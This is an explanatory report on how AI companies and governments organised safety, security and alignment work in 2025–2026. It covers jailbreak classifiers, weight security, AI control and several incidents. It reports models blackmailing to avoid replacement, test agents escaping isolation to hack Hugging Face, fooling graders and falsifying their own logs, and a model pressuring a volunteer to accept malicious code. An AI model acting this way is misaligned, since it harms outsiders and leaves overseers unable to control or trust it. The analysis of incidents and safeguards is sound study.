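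Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, later explained the decision. The model had improved so much on tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help a beginner build a biological weapon. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic also consulted biosecurity specialists at Deloitte and at SecureBio, a nonprofit, and attended a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It concluded from these discussions that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question in a subject and so could help with the whole project, rather than trying to suppress every dangerous fact.

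Mrinank Sharma was the lead author of the research behind Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's staff wrote a list of forbidden uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were close to dangerous ones. A language model then generated sample questions and answers of each kind, and the researchers used them to train other language models as classifiers. These check both the user's messages and the chatbot's reply as it appears, and can cut the reply off. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic calls the list a "constitution", though it is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. It resembles the instruction sheet that YouTube's moderators used in 2006, but is longer.

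Anthropic used slower, more accurate classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers had missed. Staff vetted organisations that needed unrestricted answers for their work, checking that they were genuine, had basic security and had kept to the usage policy. Outside firms watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. Anthropic's two reports on ASL-3 do not name the teams responsible, but this work fits its Safeguards organisation, which maintains the policies for users.

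About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, near the low end of the 5% to 10% expected under the standard. They added more than 100 controls to protect the model weights. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access was temporary. Another control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte and the network let out no more than a megabyte a second, a thief would need over eleven days to copy them, giving the security team time to notice.

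### What the classifiers stopped, and whom they obstructed

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from several tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Earlier study with 405 invited testers, over 3,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave nearly as much detail as an unguarded model |
| Later public challenge, eight questions on chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, after 50 hours on average |
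| Attacks that had extracted substantial detail from an early version | An earlier system blocked 93.1%, the version prepared for release 98.3% |
| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | The version prepared for release blocked 99.7% |

The people in the study and the challenge attacked earlier classifiers, not the ones that guarded Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 classifiers were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to bypass.

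A small failure rate in safeguards can be tolerable if the failures are independent. Suppose an attacker needs 30 answers and one attempt in 60 succeeds. He will need about 1,800 attempts, and the people monitoring accounts will have nearly 1,800 blocked messages to notice. But if he finds a universal jailbreak, the same method will get him most of the other answers too. Anthropic therefore offered outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one. It expected good, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year.

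When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model can write many variations of it for retraining the classifier. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic could produce a new classifier in 40 minutes or less and check it in an hour or two, though deploying it might take days. The same retraining raised the share of difficult but harmless biology questions wrongly blocked in a test set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Such questions are much rarer in ordinary use, so these figures overstate what most people would notice, but they are more relevant to working biologists. Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers required as "moderate".

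The conflict grew sharper in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's tests found that the model could give someone trying to make a weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch the company diverted almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Some users' sessions stopped midway through harmless work. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts inside and outside the company, then retrained it. Diversions fell by about 85%, though virology and toxicology stayed restricted. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful requests. That check matters more than the 85% figure, because a fall in diversions doesn't by itself show how many dangerous questions now get through.

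The 2025 threshold concerned beginners. In September 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientist may need only a few answers and can plausibly claim a legitimate purpose, so investigators have to judge the person and the project as well as the question. Trust and safety staff have long made such judgments, but seldom about virologists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five such cases and stressed that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal safeguards behind it.

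### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran none of its blocking classifiers for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no process that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worried about. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers.

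Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red teaming. This suggests there was little abuse, provided the model recognised it.

The gap is still the clearest evidence of what can go wrong when the work is divided. The contractors supplied the human feedback that alignment training depends on. Customers who wanted unfiltered answers had to pass a manual check by Anthropic, while contractors got them after a check by outside recruiters. In 2025 the company had promised to keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. The feedback platforms were not products, which may be why nobody tested them. Anthropic had also written that it would treat any period when its output classifiers were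 down as worse than one when a universal jailbreak was circulating, and that it expected such outages to be rare.

### The teams in 2026

| Team | Work | Closest older tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | User policies, safety mechanisms in products and the systems that run them | Trust and safety |
| Safeguards Research Team | Jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment | Trust and safety, and alignment |
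| Alignment (its blog is called Alignment Science) | Training Claude's character, testing for unintended behaviour | Alignment |
| Frontier Red Team | Finding the limits of models' abilities, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems | Security |
| Societal Impacts | How people use AI and how it affects them | Responsible AI |

Anthropic also has a separate security programme, and according to Constantin it has built a team around chemical and biological weapons risk.

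Anthropic set up the Safeguards Research Team after publishing the classifier research, and announced it on the alignment researchers' blog. Sharma led the team, which had nine other members. Anthropic expected the team's closeness to the wider Safeguards organisation to give it quick feedback on whether its methods worked in real products. The team
 could apply similar engineering to misuse and misalignment, which OpenAI had given to different teams. A program that reads transcripts for signs that a user is planning an attack can, with different instructions, look for signs that an AI agent is hiding what it has done, even if the two tasks need different experts to say what counts as suspicious.

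The other teams cooperate mainly through shared goals. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with targets for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It says that people in many departments will have to coordinate "across reporting lines" to meet the targets, and hopes that publishing them will force this coordination. One target that spans the teams is to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, outside attackers and the models themselves.

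### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic merged its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder, who became Head of Public Benefit. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also planned to enlarge all three teams. The institute hired the economist Anton Korinek; Matt Botvinick, from Google DeepMind, to study AI and the rule of law; and Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, to connect the economic research to model training. Its agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, covers the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research.

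The merger brought people who study weapons and hacking together with people who study jobs and daily use, a combination that would have been rare in research published in 2023. Both groups share the public as an audience, since the institute's stated goal is to tell the public what Anthropic learns from building its models. Anthropic expanded its Public Policy team when it founded the institute but kept the two under separate leaders, whereas Google later that year moved its responsibility staff into the division that lobbies. Still, Clark is an executive of the company whose products his staff study, and Anthropic's promise to report "candidly" does not give them a right to publish.

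The Frontier Red Team's position may have changed more. Its work on biology helped decide which protections Claude Opus 4 needed. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now describes its subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Moving the red team to an outward-looking institute does little harm if the new specialists in chemical and biological weapons have taken over the tests that affect a release. Otherwise, the people who test for the worst dangers now work in a unit designed to explain AI to the world.

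### One researcher leaves and another arrives

Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026, after two and a half years at Anthropic. In a letter posted on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted his remark about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew about a million views in two days.

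Sharma's published remarks are more general than Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI. Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that he wanted work closer to his own values. Fifteen days later, Anthropic adopted a weaker version of its safety policy. None of his reported remarks link his departure to that change, although the timing raises suspicion.

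Andrea Vallone had moved the other way in January, from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team. In three years at OpenAI, she had founded the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that in her last year there she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued.

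At an older company her subject would probably have gone to trust and safety or responsible AI, although it fits neither very well. A distressed user is not abusing the service, so there is no one to ban, and auditing error rates cannot establish what a chatbot should write to a lonely teenager. At Anthropic she joined the alignment team, which also designs Claude's character. Sharma had studied a related fault, chatbots' tendency to flatter users. A model that tells people what they want to hear may be dangerous to someone in despair. It is also a poor source of honest answers about its own work, which alignment researchers need from more capable systems.

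### Promises that became weaker

Anthropic's own documents give some support to the complaint that it relaxes its commitments when they become hard to keep. On 14 May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its security had to withstand. Its policy defined these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. They are the employees best placed to steal a model. The rule requiring a second person's approval makes such theft harder, but the company no longer had to show that its protections would stop it.

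The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. Under the old policy, it had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

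The argument is serious, since one company's pause would not remove the danger from another company's model. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and the new policy promises delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong protections, which it must then match. Anthropic has not promised to wait in a close race with at least one careless rival, which seems at least as likely as either of those situations. It did commit to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections.

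The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. The policy replaces fixed lists of safeguards with a Risk Report that the company must publish every three to six months.

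These reports have been more candid than the company's critics expected. Anthropic itself disclosed the contractors' unfiltered access, and in the same August report it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports. He thought better of the company after reading the August one, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

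Outsiders can seldom test that assumption, because Anthropic wrote the policy, chose the tests, built the classifiers, measured them and investigated their failure. In October 2026 it declared that it had met, months ahead of schedule, its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company made this comparison itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of the February report with access to unpublished material. In that part, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

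On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He still considered halting AI development itself neither feasible nor desirable. The pause went further than would be expected of a company worried only about its rivals. It was voluntary, and Amodei said such steps were ones Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time".

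## Security and alignment teams meet over AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Security teams were the last of the four to join the shared work on AI, mainly because they needed the others least. They were already well established when language models reached customers. A chatbot's bad answer exposed no customer data, and early models could not open a file or log in to a server. Security and alignment teams gained common work when models became worth stealing and, later, able to use computers.

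### Five levels of protection for model weights

Alignment researchers had their own reason to worry about theft, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, warned the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the warning was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

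In May 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
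| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach a higher security level, a company keeps the model's weights on fewer machines, gives fewer people access to them, and restricts the connections through which data can leave. RAND's researchers thought companies could not reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. These precautions hinder alignment research, because people who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights.

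No public body grades developers on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to infer each developer's level from its own policies. In February 2025 Google's frontier safety framework recommended roughly level 2 security for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and up to level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminal groups, but since the May 2025 change it hasn't covered every insider, so it doesn't fully match RAND's third level. Developers generally haven't committed publicly to security that could withstand a determined intelligence agency.

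### The model as a suspect

RAND's levels address theft of a model, while *AI Control*, a December 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research, addresses harm by the model itself. The researchers assumed that a capable model might be working against its developer and examined which precautions would still work. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote short programs and sometimes tried to hide a flaw in one. A weaker, trusted model scored how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected the few with the highest scores.

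In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, whose subtitle called language models potential "insider threats". Its researchers gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies, and models from several developers resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The situations were contrived, but a security team could recognise them.

Many of a security team's usual precautions against insiders also work on a model. But unlike an employee, whose motives other people and events have shaped, a model is shaped by the company's own training. If it misbehaves, the company can change that training as well as its security controls, though security engineers seldom know how to retrain a model. A model can also run as thousands of copies at once, and OpenAI experienced the consequences in July 2026.

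### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software service, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

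OpenAI had several chances to notice, which OpenAI set out in a technical report that August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team, which OpenAI does not identify | It saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
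| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the shared service failed | Responders opened a security incident and rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announced a break-in; the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected its agents to the break-in a day later |

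Hugging Face therefore detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. When the responders made their decision on 27 June, they knew that the activity came from a hacking test, where hacking is expected. An alignment researcher might have been more alarmed that agents meant to be isolated were cooperating. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the 5 July response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI hasn't identified the team that saw the board in May, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment researchers failed to warn the security team or whether nobody in either group knew.

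OpenAI's description of the event changed as it learned more. On 21 July it called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five weeks later it called the conduct misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. In its technical report, OpenAI put the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters and conceded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of incident.

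The security chapter covers the agents' way out of the test environment, which depended on a shared service that had unknown flaws and could reach the internet. The alignment chapter covers why the agents looked for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its surroundings, and that the model did so more as training went on.

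Neither better isolation nor better instructions would have been enough. The model had learned to look for gaps, and better isolation would not have changed that. Better instructions might have helped a great deal, since OpenAI found in later tests that its commercial product's instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. But a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still have left seven, and a single agent found and shared the 14 sets of login details that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

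The investigation was divided in the same way. OpenAI's security staff led the technical response, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. METR, working with Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair, so the published outside review did not examine why staff had missed the warnings, the question that matters most for how a company should arrange its teams.

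The two accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI described them mainly as cheating by searching for answers online. METR concluded that most of the effort against Hugging Face went into learning how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw, though the two statements may refer to different records. Security teams investigate from logs and alignment teams from transcripts, and an agent that can alter either one is a problem for both professions.

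OpenAI's remedies also required researchers and security engineers to work together, separately from the reorganisation of its safety teams. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or sabotage, but it had not run them on these tests. It now requires them for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An alarm alerts both researchers and security engineers. For the most serious alarms, they must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had trained the monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour better after studying the incident.

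OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights and began replacing the keys that protected them. It used these protections, which companies had developed to keep thieves from running their models, to keep its own staff from running a model that had misbehaved.

### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software

Less than three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. On 28 July its Security Team noticed unusual data leaving a research system through a network that hides the source of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the people running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it.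 The volunteer refused. AISI declared a security incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

AISI ran the same hacking exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43 (21%), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates come from a single exercise, and the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

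This was a security incident in that a security team raised the alarm, but it wasn't an ordinary breach. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and their targets were outsiders. The agents did not escape from their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The route the data took set off the alarm, not the deception. AISI said that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

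AISI then ran two inquiries. The first led to tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The second treated the failure of alignment as "an additional dimension" of the incident (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attacked (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's alignment team published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

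Whether Mythos 5 took the people it targeted for part of the exercise makes no difference to a security team, because the code was malicious and the volunteer was real either way. It matters a great deal to an alignment team, which needs to know whether the model showed poor judgment or was willing to harm someone it knew was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

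That evidence weakens the excuse, though a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal what guided its earlier actions. It also exposes a weakness in the kind of monitoring OpenAI had just expanded, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find a harmless explanation there and let the action pass. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

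Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. In each, an outside partner had built a hacking test that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic published the findings as an alignment assessment, although security teams ordinarily handle configuration errors.

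AISI now looks for the same conduct before a model's release. In September its Red Team put GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, through hacking exercises in which another model simulated everything outside the agent. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reported that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Such exercises use security methods to test a model's alignment, and because the targets are simulated, a model that fails cannot harm outsiders.

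Companies still decide which incidents outsiders may examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. That access would help them find causes in training, but they would also need to interview the staff who saw the warnings.

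### Governments change the name

Governments had begun to favour the word "security" before either incident. On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name used neither "safety" nor "security", but the center's new brief focused on national security risks, foreign AI systems and voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

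The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security" for developers of the most advanced models. These developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code treats theft by people and escape by models as related problems. For example, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

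Critics argued that the new language narrowed the agenda. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's work. Bias usually involves no attacker, so people working to a security agenda can easily miss it. Europe made a smaller change in the same direction. Earlier drafts of the code had listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but the final version leaves developers to decide whether it is serious enough to assess. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the US safety institute's research partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

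Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. That claim has largely held for alignment. AISI announced a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after the renaming, and in its study of Mythos 5 it examined why a model had attempted an attack that no person intended. The claim is weaker for responsible AI. Equality and data protection regulators can still act when an employer or a lender discriminates, but they don't have AISI's early access to the underlying model and usually see only the finished product.

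## OpenAI in 2026: safety teams report to research

OpenAI put its safety teams, including the people who test for catastrophic risk, under a research executive in July 2026, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, citing Wired, described the changes to the teams that align OpenAI's most powerful models as messy.

### February: one team closes and another gets a head

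In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Josh Achiam had led since September 2024, and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". The team's work included explaining the company's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. A separate Alignment team did the technical research, as *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* notes, though Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* describes the Mission Alignment team as a successor to Superalignment.

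OpenAI therefore probably lost little technical research through the closure. But it did lose a group that had no product of its own to release and could ask whether the company was living up to its mission. In his new post, Achiam planned to study how the world would change in response to AI, a less awkward subject for an employee than his employer's conduct. He resigned in early July.

Also in February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, the team that measured whether new models could cause a catastrophe, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Preparedness had lacked a single head for most of a year, and his hiring again made catastrophic risk one person's whole job for a few months.

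### July: a new line to the chief research officer

On 10 July WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems. By mid-August OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety".

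AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article, traces the reporting line one step further, from Glaese to Chen. The table includes the division of Preparedness as OpenAI described it in August.

| Work | Spring 2026 | After the summer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Heidecke | Jain → Glaese → Chen |
| Alignment research | Glaese | Glaese → Chen |
| Catastrophic risk | Scandinaro, as head of Preparedness | Separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement → Jain → Glaese → Chen |
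| Formal decisions on dangerous models | Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | The same procedure, which OpenAI said in August it would develop further |

This was a merger by the definitions used earlier, because people who dealt with the misuse of ChatGPT now answered to the head of alignment. The safety teams reported to a research executive who already had a safety job, not to someone who sold products.

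The formal procedure also gives warnings a second route to top executives. OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as a group of leaders from across the company, so its recommendations do not have to go through Glaese. When OpenAI published a governance document for regulators in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. How independent this route is depends on who sits in the group, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in 2025, left the company in July.

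### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and TNW published an article based on that report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

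Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that senior people are each in charge of one subject and that the work continues, and apparently nobody lost a job. In its statement, OpenAI did not contradict the report that Scandinaro had moved to a narrower role covering the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and it did not name a head of Preparedness.

The dispute is over whether the remaining arrangement amounts to a team. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI assigned the subjects to senior staff within existing teams, which would mean the team was dispersed. OpenAI says the leads share a manager, though that manager, Jain, also runs the rest of safety systems. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know whether the testers still share a budget and agenda, and who combines their findings.

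That last task matters because dangers can combine. A model might not be quite good enough at biology to help a beginner make a weapon, but be good enough at hacking to steal unpublished methods from a laboratory's server. The biology and cybersecurity leads could each correctly report a result just below the threshold, and somebody would still have to notice what the two abilities make possible together. Under Scandinaro, this was clearly the job of the head of Preparedness. OpenAI says it now falls to Jain or to the Safety Advisory Group.

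OpenAI's reply affects the arguments TNW had made before receiving it. TNW was concerned that the specialists now sat in the teams building the product, where nobody might have the standing to call a model too dangerous. It also gave the opposite case, that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, whereas specialists working beside the engineers can get them acted on. If the leads report to the head of safety, the concern is weaker, because they have a manager whose job is to back them. The promised benefit is also weaker, except to the extent that Jain's whole organisation moved closer to the engineers in July.

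### Earlier influence, or less power to refuse

In his memo, Chen justified the July merger by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

This is a reasonable argument. If a new model arrives every few weeks, a team that sees each one only at the end has little time to test it and can do little except approve or delay it. A team that is present during training can ask for different rewards or data while changes are still easy to make. Deception and disregard for limits are also hard to filter out after training, unlike questions about nerve gas, which a classifier can catch.

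Critics replied, according to TNW's summary, that safety staff who answer to a research executive are less independent than staff with their own reporting line, and find it harder to delay or stop a launch. If Jain wants to stop a model that its developers want to release, the first two people who can settle the dispute are Glaese and Chen, who are both also responsible for research. Jan Leike, whose Superalignment team OpenAI had dissolved in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. In the memo, Chen also took the faster pace as given, which a safety head with a separate line to the chief executive might have questioned.

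Both sides could be right, since a team may gain influence over how a company builds its models and lose the power to stop them. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often early influence fails, which is hard to tell from outside. OpenAI would rarely block a finished model if safety staff catch the faults earlier, as Chen expects, or if they are overruled, as his critics expect. A small number of cancelled launches would therefore support neither side. Actual cancellations are more informative, and OpenAI slowed one model and shelved another within three months of the merger.

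### Astra, August and September

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than the level below.

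At the critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

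In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave priority to safety and alignment research when it moved work into more secure computing environments.

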